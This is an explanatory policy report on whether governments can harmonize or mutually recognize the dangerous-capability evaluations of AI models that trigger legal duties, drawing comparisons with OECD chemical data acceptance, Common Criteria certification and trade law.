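# Harmonization and mutual recognition of the AI evaluations that trigger legal duties

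## What trigger evaluations are and what it means to recognize another country's test

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Several governments have begun to attach legal duties to these tests in different ways, so a company with customers in many countries may have to satisfy several authorities for the same model. Trade in chemicals, medicines and electronics raised the same problem long ago. Governments dealt with it partly through harmonization, which makes countries' rules or test methods the same or nearly the same, and partly through mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results even where their rules differ. Whether either would work for AI is an open question.

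Suppose a developer has tested how much a new model helps with biological weapons. It wants to sell the model in the European Union, an American state with its own AI law, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea, and all five governments want assurance. The problem is whether the developer can send them all the same result or must test five times.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states that studies and coordinates economic policy, sorts the costs of divergent national rules into three kinds in *Why does international regulatory co‑operation matter and what is it?* A firm has to find out what each country requires, adapt its product, and prove to each authority that it has complied. A shared test would mainly reduce the cost of proving compliance. The developer would still have to learn and adapt to any rules that differ.

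### Trigger evaluations and compute thresholds

A trigger evaluation is a test of an AI model whose result starts, raises or lifts a duty under a law or under a safety framework that the developer has published. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI) from the research organization RAND, describes both kinds. Under Anthropic's framework at that time, a model's performance on evaluations determined its safety level, which determined the safeguards the company had to put in place. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues wrote that under the EU AI Act, a worrying result could "plausibly" lead the regulator to demand safety measures or more information, take the model off the market or, in extreme cases, fine the company.

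The word "plausibly" marks a difference between the two cases. Anthropic had written down in advance what would follow from a result. Under the European law, as Paskov and colleagues read it, an official has to decide what the result means before a duty applies. This report counts both as trigger evaluations, but a foreign government that wanted to rely on the second kind would have to ask whose judgement it was accepting along with the score.

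A compute threshold, by contrast, is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies whatever the model can do. The best-known is the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) describes it as a proxy for capability, which rests on the assumption that the models that take the most computation to train are the most likely to pose serious risks. Applying the threshold requires no testing, so it covers a harmless model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but not a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers whose models exceed the threshold have to test them, and what happens to those developers afterwards depends on a trigger evaluation. Two governments could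 therefore use the same threshold and still disagree about every test that follows.

### The five layers of a test

It helps to take a trigger evaluation apart, because governments can share some parts of it and keep others to themselves.

| Layer | What it settles | In the biological weapons case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which ability or event matters | Useful help to a novice, or useful help to a trained biologist |
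| Test method | How to measure it | Written questions about laboratory work, or a trial with human volunteers |
| Tester | Who runs the test | The developer, a hired firm or a government institute |
| Report | What the regulator gets to read | A bare score, or a full account of how the tester got it |
| Decision | What follows from the result | Release, release with safeguards, or no release |

A test method includes the elicitation and the harness as well as the questions. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's best performance, and it can change the result greatly. Suppose a model completes a hard task 20% of the time when given one attempt. If a tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the success rate rises to about 89% (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). The harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and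 instructions during the test, can also change the score.

This makes "the same test" harder to define. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed shared guidance so far, and it separates how testers score a model's answers from how they obtain them. Under this guidance, testers should always score by the same criteria, but they need not use the same prompts and settings, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are little guide to what the model could do with a better one. The guidance also uses "elicitation" slightly more broadly than the sense above, to mean drawing out whatever level of ability suits the test's purpose.

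The organization behind that guidance (the Network) links government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member. The federal government is the American member, and the states whose laws a developer has to obey do not belong.

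Three public bodies matter most as testers or as readers of tests:

- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It may run evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to run them.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute (until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute), tests models for the British government. It has no legal power to make companies hand them over, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out.
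- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the United States government's testing body, within the Department of Commerce. It also works through voluntary agreements: *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 guest post on the OECD's AI site, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as parties to them.

So the AI Office can compel a company to cooperate, while the other two have to ask. A private firm may also do the testing, in which case a regulator needs a reason to trust it. Accreditation, in which a recognized body formally confirms that a tester is competent and independent, provides one.

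The Hiroshima reporting framework already provides one common format for reports. It is a voluntary questionnaire, run by the OECD for the G7 group of large democracies, in which organizations describe how they manage AI risks. But it covers a company's general practices, and a regulator judging one model needs to know how the tester worked. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, summarizes a Canadian argument that evaluators should practice "selective disclosure" by explaining their purpose and method openly but withholding sensitive material, such as question sets on biological or chemical weapons. A foreign regulator might want to see those question sets before trusting a reassuring score.

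### Why the same score can lead to different duties

Regulators can agree on one layer and still disagree on the next. In a hypothetical case, two regulators accept the same trigger, method, tester and report. The model answered 62 of 100 questions about dangerous laboratory work correctly. Both regulators accept this score, but one orders extra safeguards because its limit is 60, while the other orders nothing because its limit is 70.

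The two regulators could reach different decisions even if they both set the limit at 70%. Suppose a model scores 62% on a test of 100 questions. If those questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool, the 95% margin of error is about 9.5 points either way, so the range extends to about 71.5%. A regulator that acts only when the score itself passes 70% would leave the model alone, while one that acts unless the tester can rule out a true score above 70% would have to step in. The regulators disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and improving the test would not resolve that.

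Chemical regulators have used this arrangement for years. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a participating country has to accept a safety study from a laboratory in another participating country if the study followed the shared guidelines and principles of laboratory practice. But the OECD says that how the country "interprets study results is its own prerogative". The OECD estimates that the system, together with the wider harmonization of chemical safety tools, saves more than 309 million euros a year. Governments can evidently save a good deal of money without agreeing on the decision, but they did have to agree on the guidelines and the laboratory practice. It is less clear that AI testing has an equivalent of either.

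### Four ways to share a test

Harmonization can apply to any of the five layers, so it helps to ask which one a proposal covers. The Network's guidance harmonizes method. It builds on a draft from the American standards agency, NIST, and gives evaluators in every member country the same advice on choosing, running and checking automated tests. The Network leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and "human uplift" studies, which measure whether people perform a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search. A serious test for help with biological weapons would probably need some of these. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi want harmonization to begin with agreed capability thresholds, which belong to the trigger layer. They also warn governments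 against settling on the lowest common denominator.

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each government accepts test results or certificates produced under the other's system, even where the rules differ. An OECD study of such arrangements distinguishes two forms. Under the broader form, mutual recognition of rules, a product that may lawfully be sold in one country may be sold in the other. The OECD found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. The narrower form, usually called a mutual recognition agreement, covers only the competence of testers. A laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the rules of the importing country, which keeps all its own requirements but does not test again. The OECD counted more than 130 of these agreements.

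Applied to AI, the narrow form might have UK AISI test a model against European requirements and the AI Office accept the result. Britain would likewise accept the AI Office's tests against British requirements. Under the broad form, the AI Office would accept the model because it had met British requirements. An objection to the broad form, such as that Europe would be importing British standards, does not apply to the narrow one. Some governments have begun preparing for recognition. In October 2026 Britain and Canada promised to develop "interoperable standards to enable recognition" of AI security practices, in a statement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer republished as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Neither has yet agreed to accept the other's results.

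Under unilateral equivalence, one government decides, without an agreement, to treat compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own. For example, South Korea could announce that a developer that had filed the report the EU requires had also met its Korean duty. The EU would owe nothing in return, and South Korea could later reverse its decision.

Portability, as used here, applies only to evaluation reports. A report is portable if a regulator other than its first recipient can interpret and use it. In Christoph's example, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could judge whether an evaluation met the regulator's own threshold, without ordering a duplicate, if every report stated which version of the model the testers had, how much access they got, how they elicited its abilities, which statistical tests they applied and which hazards they covered. He expects that without a common structure,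 the developer would end up preparing five different packages. Paskov and colleagues use "portability" for how easily different institutions can run a test on their own equipment, so a test can be portable in their sense even if the report on it is useless to regulators abroad.

### Three views, and the questions that divide them

One view is that governments should accept each other's test results. A developer would test once, to an agreed standard, and participating governments could not require another test merely because the first took place in another country.

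Christoph takes a middle position. He wants regulators to agree on what a report must contain, so that they can recognize results "without full mutual recognition", while each decides the substance of its own safety standards. Unlike under the first view, a regulator may read the foreign report, find it inadequate and order a new test.

The remaining view is that each government should test for itself, or at least keep the ability to do so. Christoph concedes that countries hoping to build an AI industry may prefer a domestic system, even a more expensive one, because it gives them their own evaluators.

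Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the tests and the testers. If the laws require different tests, there may be little to recognize. A score on a set of written questions, for example, cannot replace a trial with volunteers, however good the tester. If different testers get different results from the same model, a regulator that accepts a foreign result is also accepting the foreign tester's skill at elicitation, which strengthens the case for a second test.

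Access to models depends on politics as much as on technology. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The testers regained access in October. Asked how long it would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A government in that position could conclude that it should rely on American test results, since it may have no others, or that it should never depend on them.

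It is also unclear who would vouch for the testers. Mutual recognition agreements for goods rely on accreditation bodies and international standards for laboratories. For AI, Christoph was still asking the European Commission in February 2026 to begin defining a lightweight route to accreditation, and he said there were few qualified evaluators.

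## The case for accepting one another's test results

The main argument for mutual recognition is that it avoids duplicate work. If a competent team in London has already found out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a team in Brussels that repeats the work spends money and expert time to learn much the same thing. Regulators in other fields made this argument decades ago. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), which obliged governments to accept each other's chemical safety studies, cited the need to "utilise more effectively scarce test facilities and specialist manpower".

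AI testers are scarce too. When Microsoft agreed to let CAISI and UK AISI test its models before release, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said such testing depends on expertise "uniquely held by institutions like CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK" (ITPro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). Suppose it takes six specialists four weeks to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. If five governments each ran the test, they would use 120 person-weeks. If one government ran it and the other four each spent two person-weeks studying the report, the total would fall to 32, leaving 88 for testing other models or for other dangers.

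Howell and Ifayemi list further benefits of consistent rules in general, not only of recognition. Developers could release a model in several countries more efficiently, so people there would get it sooner. Small firms would gain in particular, because they find compliance costs harder to absorb. Countries with little capacity to make AI policy could adopt good practices that others had worked out. Recognition would help those countries directly, since a government with no testing institute could rely on a government that has one.

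Recognition speeds up a release by weeks mainly when governments test one after another, as the White House reportedly wanted American and British testers to do in September 2026. Tests that run at the same time delay a release only as long as the slowest one takes. Recognition could also save time if the same few engineers at the company have to support every test.

### Who has proposed it for AI

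In 2024 Howell and Ifayemi suggested that the government institutes in the Network might one day recognize each other's evaluations, "without requiring the development of fully aligned regulatory regimes". They thought it would help if each institute had proper access to models, if each had enough resources and authority for the others to rely on its work, and if the institutes agreed either on which tests to run or on each other's competence to choose suitable ones. This last choice matters because governments that trust each other's testers can let methods differ and change. The Network had not yet formally met, and Howell and Ifayemi said it was difficult to judge how practical recognition would be.

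*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sorts the tasks shared by the AI Office and UK AISI according to how closely the two should work together. It lists "Mutually recognise evaluation results" as a joint activity, but only as a single entry in a table. It gives more detail on the steps around recognition. The two bodies could begin with a memorandum of understanding, agree on who evaluates which systems, and find consistent ways to accredit those who develop evaluations. UK AISI might lead on new test methods, while the AI Office worked on standard frameworks and their place in regulation. At the time, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so recognition would at first have consisted almost entirely of the AI Office accepting UK AISI's results.

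Thurnherr and colleagues thought that UK AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could be important both to the AI Office and to developers trying to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. But they also advised keeping some work separate, such as pre-release testing for sensitive national security threats, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely. These two pieces of advice are in tension, since many of the evaluations that trigger legal duties are of this sensitive kind. The brief's case for cooperation is therefore clearest for the less sensitive tests, which are also less likely to trigger a legal duty.

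Developers would save the most from recognition, but in recent public statements they have asked for something weaker. Microsoft told ITPro that it planned to share testing priorities and methods with other institutes through the Network, which is harmonization of method. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want safety standards that industry leads and governments oversee. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, have joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Its signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies will permit some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not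 signed. None of these reports mentions a company asking one government to accept another's results, perhaps because so much government testing is still voluntary that a company can decline a second test it finds wasteful.

Advocates can point out that the laws have begun to resemble each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared legislation up to June 2026 and found four measures for developers of frontier models that recur in American state bills and abroad. Similar duties make it easier for one test to serve several laws, though the tests required may still differ.

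### How chemical regulators accept each other's studies

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system is the longest-running example of what the advocates want. For a company that hopes to sell a new pesticide in several countries, it works roughly like this:

1. The company finds out which studies each country demands. Every government keeps the right to decide this for itself.
2. A laboratory carries out each study according to one of the OECD's more than 160 test guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice.
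3. The government of the country where the laboratory stands inspects it and audits some of its studies.
4. The other governments must accept the study as evidence.
5. Each government decides what the study means and whether to allow the pesticide.

The duty in step 4 is legally binding on governments, but the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* makes clear that using the guidelines in their own testing is only a recommendation. A government may therefore let its laboratories use other methods, but it cannot reject a foreign study for using the OECD's methods.

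Good laboratory practice concerns how a laboratory organizes and records its work, whatever the science. One named person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. The laboratory sets out the study's design in a written plan and notes any departure from it. Staff who had no part in the study check that it followed the principles, and the laboratory keeps the raw data. An AI evaluator could adopt most of this now. The raw data would be the full logs of what the model received and produced, and the plan would fix the number of attempts before anyone saw a score.

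Governments soon decided not to rely on the laboratories' own word. In 1989 they limited the duty to data from countries with an authority that inspects laboratories and audits studies, according to the Government of Canada's guidance on laboratory standards. According to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, a team of inspectors from other countries evaluates each country's inspection programme every ten years. Between evaluations, a government with good reason for doubt can ask for information about a particular laboratory. A company can tell the OECD if a country rejects a study that met the rules.

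The system now covers the 38 OECD members and seven other countries. A country outside the OECD joins provisionally and becomes a full participant only after the OECD has evaluated its inspection programme. While China was in talks to join, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell wrote in *China in Talks to Join the OECD System* that China would have to start accepting foreign data at the provisional stage. The firm noted that this would probably conflict with Chinese rules requiring companies to carry out certain environmental and aquatic toxicity studies in China. Such a rule prevents any recognition of foreign results for the studies it covers, however good the foreign laboratory is.

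A company spends about 21.5 million euros on testing one new active ingredient for a pesticide. From surveys of industry, the OECD estimated that without its system for accepting one another's test results, a second country would refuse about 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides (such as disinfectants) and 30% of the data on industrial chemicals, because the two countries would have developed slightly different methods. Companies would then have to repeat the tests. Avoiding these repeat tests accounts for about 314 million of the 318 million euros that the OECD's programme saves each year before costs. The other 4 million or so comes from common formats for companies' dossiers and governments' reviews of pesticides.

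On these figures, accepting the results is worth about 75 times as much as agreeing on how to write them up. That is a good argument for full recognition over a common report format, but it may not apply to every AI test. Rerunning a set of written questions on a model costs very little compared with repeating animal studies. The comparison is closer for AI tests that require trials with human volunteers or weeks of probing by weapons experts.

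The OECD's estimate leaves out the value of reaching the market sooner, which industry sources thought could be about as large as the saving on tests. Recognition needs a permanent organization as well as a signed agreement, and the programme costs governments, industry and the OECD about 8.4 million euros a year, including the cost of 42 meetings.

### Security products and transatlantic trade

Chemistry changes slowly, so software may be a fairer comparison. The Common Criteria are an international standard for stating and checking the security that products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems provide. A vendor pays an approved laboratory to evaluate one version of its product. A national certification body, usually under the country's cybersecurity agency, supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate. About thirty governments recognize these certificates under the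 Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, and their experts periodically assess each other's certification bodies.

Some of these governments issue certificates, while others only accept them. Those that only accept them benefit from the testing without having to build laboratories, which is close to what advocates of AI recognition want for small countries. A government may refuse a certificate if recognizing it would conflict with its law, and the arrangement makes particular allowance for products that will protect classified information.

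Governments narrowed this arrangement in 2014. The standard has seven increasingly demanding levels of assurance, and participants had recognized certificates up to level 4. But vendors could largely write their own security claims, and evaluations of similar products by different laboratories were hard to compare. Under the revised arrangement, participants still recognize certificates up to level 2, but recognition above that requires a shared profile, which is a detailed set of requirements and tests that experts from several countries have agreed on for one type of product. A smaller group of European governments, which trusted each other more, continued to recognize higher levels among themselves under a separate agreement.

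In 1998, the European Community and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement of the narrow kind, in which each side recognizes the other's testers but not its rules. It covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices, and inspections of medicine factories. Each side nominated its own testing bodies, and the other could challenge their competence. Each side kept the right to decide how much protection its public should have.

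The results varied widely by area. Recognition worked for telecommunications and electromagnetic interference. In electrical safety, the American workplace safety agency kept its own procedure for approving laboratories, and the Europeans suspended that part of the agreement in the early 2000s. For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration had three years to judge whether European inspectors were equivalent to its own but did not finish. The two sides wrote a new annex in 2017, and by July 2019, two decades after the original agreement, the agency had recognized the inspectors of every EU member state. This recognition covered only factory inspections, and each side still decides which medicines to approve.

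Trade officials negotiated the 1998 agreement, but safety agencies had to carry it out and were legally responsible if a dangerous product reached the market. An AI agreement would face the same problem if foreign ministries signed it and the AI Office or an American state's attorney general had to rely on the test results.

### What trade law already requires

Most governments have already promised to consider foreign test results. Article 6 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers conformity assessment, meaning any procedure for determining whether a product meets a technical regulation or standard. Members must accept the results of other members' procedures "whenever possible", even if those procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the assurance is equivalent. They may first want to consult about whether the foreign testers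 are competent and will remain so. Accreditation counts as an indication of competence, and a government may limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting government has designated. The article also encourages members to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks, and to let foreign testing bodies take part in their procedures on equal terms.

These duties are limited. The importing government judges whether the assurance is equivalent, and governments are encouraged to negotiate but not obliged to agree. The duties are weaker for American states, which count as local governments, because a member need only take the "reasonable measures" available to it to secure their compliance.

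It is also unclear whether Article 6 covers AI models. The agreement applies to products, while a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, applies to services. A medical scanner with an AI model inside it is a product. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO members have disagreed since the late 1990s about how to classify downloaded software. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, which suggests that European officials thought the agreement covered at least part of the Act. But the Act also regulates AI in physical products, so the notification does not settle whether the agreement covers general-purpose models. The services treaty allows, but does not require, members to recognize each other's licences and certificates for service suppliers.

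Another difficulty is that Article 6 may not cover trigger evaluations. Conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets a requirement, whereas a test of dangerous abilities may determine which requirements apply. A government unwilling to accept foreign results could therefore argue that such a test falls outside Article 6. A developer could answer that the law requires the test, so the test is part of showing compliance. Given these doubts, Article 6 is more useful as a reason to open negotiations than as a way to force a regulator to accept a result.

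### Whether AI tests meet the conditions

The three schemes share four conditions. Governments agree in advance on a method, or at least on whose rules the tester will apply. The product on sale is the same as the product tested. Somebody supervises the testers, and each government keeps some right to refuse.

AI evaluation has the most trouble with method. In its account of what Network members agree on, UK AISI describes the science of evaluation as fast-moving, and the points of agreement include basic matters such as the need for a clear objective. The Network's guidance goes further, but only for automated tests. Formal standards may come too late to help. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that the main international standards bodies usually revise a standard every five years, although their committees may start a revision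 sooner.

Advocates can reply that an agreed method can still be revised. The OECD has amended its chemical guidelines almost every year since 1981, and in 2018 its governing council let a specialist committee make the changes, since they were purely technical. A similar committee for AI tests could meet every few months. The OECD can publish its methods in full because publication does not affect how a pesticide performs in a test. If AI evaluators publish their questions, however, developers may train a model on them, even by accident, which makes its score meaningless. Governments would therefore have to agree on a method while keeping part of it secret, possibly from each other.

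The second condition, that the product stays the same, is partly easier to meet for AI than for chemicals. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a digital file, and a regulator can confirm that two copies are identical by computing a short code from each and comparing the codes. However, customers use a whole system, including the developer's instructions, filters and tools, and a developer can change any of these overnight or supply different ones in different countries. UK AISI reports that Singapore's institute has written separate guidance for the Network on testing systems as opposed to models. Common Criteria certificates address a similar problem by covering only the version the laboratory evaluated. A vendor that changes the product must either show that the change does not affect the product's security or have it evaluated again.

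Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous after the test, because people find better ways to use it. A new harness may let it finish tasks that it failed six months earlier. A result would therefore need an expiry date as well as a version number, so that a government that accepted it would know when to ask for a new test.

AI testers are largely unsupervised. Foreign inspectors do not visit UK AISI or CAISI as they visit the authorities that oversee chemical laboratories, and no settled system accredits private AI evaluators. Howell and Ifayemi's condition about access is also harder to meet for AI than for chemicals. A laboratory can usually obtain a sample of a pesticide, but an institute without legal powers needs the developer's consent, and perhaps another government's. If the American request of September 2026 had remained in force, a country that relied on British results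 would have had no new ones.

A right to refuse test results is easy to write into an agreement but difficult to limit. The Common Criteria arrangement has an exception for classified information, which affects a small part of the market. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks almost all concern national security, so the same exception in an AI agreement could cover most of the tests that trigger duties. The chemical system is stricter, since a government breaches a binding decision if it refuses a study that met the rules. An AI agreement would probably need something in between, such as requiring a government that refuses a result to give written reasons and say what further evidence would be enough.

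### Starting with a narrow class of tests

An advocate can accept all of this and still argue for starting small. Howell and Ifayemi place recognition at a later stage, after the institutes have developed trusted ways to evaluate models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that when a test is too sensitive to coordinate, the two bodies could still align on its less sensitive parts. The history of the chemical system supports this gradual approach. OECD governments began in 1971 by sharing information about a few known hazards, such as mercury, and turned to common test methods only later in the decade. The OECD partly credits the system's success to its gradual growth from a focused beginning.

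The group of countries can also be small. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* favours developing standards on testing and measurement among the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea. They are fairly close politically and could move quickly, but the paper rates the group's legitimacy as low, and China would be outside it.

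Britain and Canada would be an obvious pair to start with. According to the statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, their October 2026 partnership includes regular exchanges on evaluation methods as well as work on standards, and they will explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". Their institutes could first run a few automated tests that the Network's guidance already covers on the same model, then compare scores and logs. If the results agreed closely enough, each government would accept the other's results for any model whose file matched the one tested, for perhaps six months, and would give written reasons for any refusal. They could add agent tests or volunteer trials once they had a method for them.

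This plan starts with automated tests, where there is least to gain because they are cheap to repeat. The expensive tests would come last, if at all. An early agreement would be useful mainly for showing officials whether they could rely on each other's work. The 1998 agreement suggests that this benefit is not trivial, since its medicines annex failed on that question.

Governments could also limit recognition to certain kinds of results. A foreign finding that a model has a dangerous ability is easier to accept than a finding that it does not. If British testers get a model to carry out a serious cyberattack in a simulation, a Korean regulator can examine the logs and perhaps repeat the attack, and it hardly matters whether the testers were skilled or lucky. If the testers fail, the regulator has to ask how hard they tried and whether a better team would have succeeded. Governments could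 therefore agree first that an alarming result in one country counts in all of them, which requires much less trust in the testers. Developers would have little reason to campaign for such an agreement, because they want other countries to accept reassuring results.

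## The case for a common report and separate decisions

Under mutual recognition, a regulator would mostly have to trust that foreign testers who reported a reassuring result had tried hard enough. Supporters of the middle view would rather give the regulator the facts in a common report and let it decide.

In February 2026, Christoph argued for this based more on cost than on diplomacy. If one set of documents satisfies the EU and other regulators can also use it, a developer saves money by sending the same set to all of them. European requirements could then spread even if no other government formally adopted them. The AI Office could begin alone by publishing a template, which Christoph wanted it to do before enforcement began in August 2026. He also wanted allied regulators and institutes to agree on the minimum contents by the next meeting of the Network's directors. He called this "a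 lower bar" than agreeing on safety standards.

But the OECD's figures for chemicals suggest that a shared format saves little by itself, so the value of Christoph's proposal depends on how often a regulator could decide from the report alone.

### One summary and two decisions

Here is how Christoph's template might look for an invented test of whether a new model can break into computer networks.

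| Item | Why a regulator needs it | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer may change the model between the test and the release | The copy finished on 3 March, with a code that identifies the file |
| Tester and access | Testers who can only send prompts may miss what the model would do without its refusals | An outside firm with experience of such tests, for four weeks, with refusals switched off but no access to the weights |
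| Elicitation | A half-hearted attempt makes a model look safe | A harness with a command line and a web browser; ten attempts at each task |
| Statistics | A score from a few tasks may be luck | 40 tasks. The model solved 14 (35%) at least once in ten attempts, with a 95% range of about 20% to 50%. Its average success on a single attempt was 12%, with a range of 5% to 19% |
| Hazards covered | A reader might take a missing danger for an absent one | Cyberattacks only |
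| Known limits | Real conditions may differ from the test | Nobody was defending the simulated networks |

Suppose a regulator in Tokyo requires extra safeguards when a model can solve more than 15% of such tasks in ten attempts, because attackers can keep trying. The model solved 35%, and even the bottom of the range is above the limit, so Tokyo orders the safeguards. A regulator in Canberra sets its limit at 25% on a single attempt, because it assumes a failed break-in alerts the defenders. The model solved 12%, and the top of the range is 19%, so Canberra orders nothing. Neither regulator ran a test or had to accept the other's decision.

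If the tester had reported only the single-attempt figure, Tokyo could not have calculated the ten-attempt figure it needed. If every task were equally hard, a 12% chance on each attempt would give about a 72% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup>). In the example the figure is only 35%, because the model solved some tasks repeatedly and never solved 26 others. Tokyo would have needed a second test, or at least the logs of the first. A template that required success counts for every task would let each regulator calculate the rate its own rule uses.

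The entry on known limits could reduce the testing a regulator needs to order. A regulator worried about well-defended networks would see that nobody had tested the model against one, and could order only that test. For red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave, Christoph also wants the report to state how long the testers worked and under what constraints.

The example works because both limits concern the same kind of task. If Canberra's rule had required a different set of tasks, or a trial with volunteers, even a clear report would not have helped, because it would have covered the wrong test. Christoph does not want to standardize methods, because different approaches may catch different dangers. But Microsoft, according to IT Brief Australia, regards the lack of consistent measurement as a major gap and argues that nobody can properly assess progress if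 every organization measures in its own way. How much consistency matters depends on how a regulator writes its limits. A regulator that asks whether a model gives serious help to a novice can weigh evidence from several kinds of test, but one that sets a maximum score on a particular test needs results from that test.

Both regulators in the example also take the tester's word that it made ten serious attempts at each task. Christoph argues that the European Commission should address this by endorsing minimum conditions for outside evaluators, covering their independence and access, alongside the template. A regulator would then have some reason to believe the summary, though it still could not check the work without the logs.

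### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework is the main attempt so far at a common international report. G7 leaders began the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 to agree on principles for advanced AI. That December, their digital ministers adopted a package that included a code of conduct (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The voluntary code encourages developers to take 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognize AI-generated content. At first, nobody monitored whether companies followed it.

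At a meeting in Trento in March 2024, G7 ministers promised to develop ways of monitoring the code and asked the OECD for help. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and piloted it between 9 July and 6 September. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024), 20 organizations from ten countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. One aim after the pilot was to compare the questionnaire with existing reporting schemes, so that companies would not have to report the same information twice. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris.

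The questionnaire has a good deal of political support. By January 2026, 57 countries had joined a "Friends Group" that backs the Hiroshima process, so a useful report in this format would have many potential readers. But a company can file only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot file.

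In 2024 Howell and Ifayemi urged the G7 to add more detail to the code, including thresholds, a list of relevant risks and a description of what each document should contain. The OECD did little of this in the first version of its questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. It has 39 questions in seven sections, and companies answer most of the questions in free text. Several questions concern evaluations. Companies have to describe how they test whether a model is fit to leave development, and say whether they measure risk quantitatively or qualitatively and "with what caveats". They also explain how they use independent experts, when they test in secure environments and how the results affect what they do next.

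The OECD comes closest to asking for results when it asks which kinds of information a company includes in its public documents. The options include the "details and results" of safety evaluations, so a company can say that it publishes its results without giving any. The OECD does not ask which version of a model the company tested, how many attempts it allowed or what score would have stopped the release.

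### Who filed in the first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in the spring of 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. Nine of the 25 came from Japan and seven from the United States, where the filers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The rest came from Canada, Germany, Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Most filers were large companies, but some were advisory firms and one was a preparatory school in South Korea.

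The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers the first 20 reports. Amazon and four others filed too late to be included. The OECD found that companies' methods varied as much as the risks that concerned them. Some assessed dangers to society as a whole, while others looked at particular applications. Many combined numerical measures with expert judgement, and many used red-teaming or AI-assisted testing. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) called these methods increasingly sophisticated and found larger technology firms further along in dealing with systemic risks.

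Hersey (2025), writing for the news service MLex, was less impressed. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, he attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured questionnaire. He also noticed that companies often referred to EU legislation when they explained their approach, even though the document was for the G7. This gives Christoph's economic argument some support, but mentioning a law in a general account of company policy is very different from sending one government the test report written for another.

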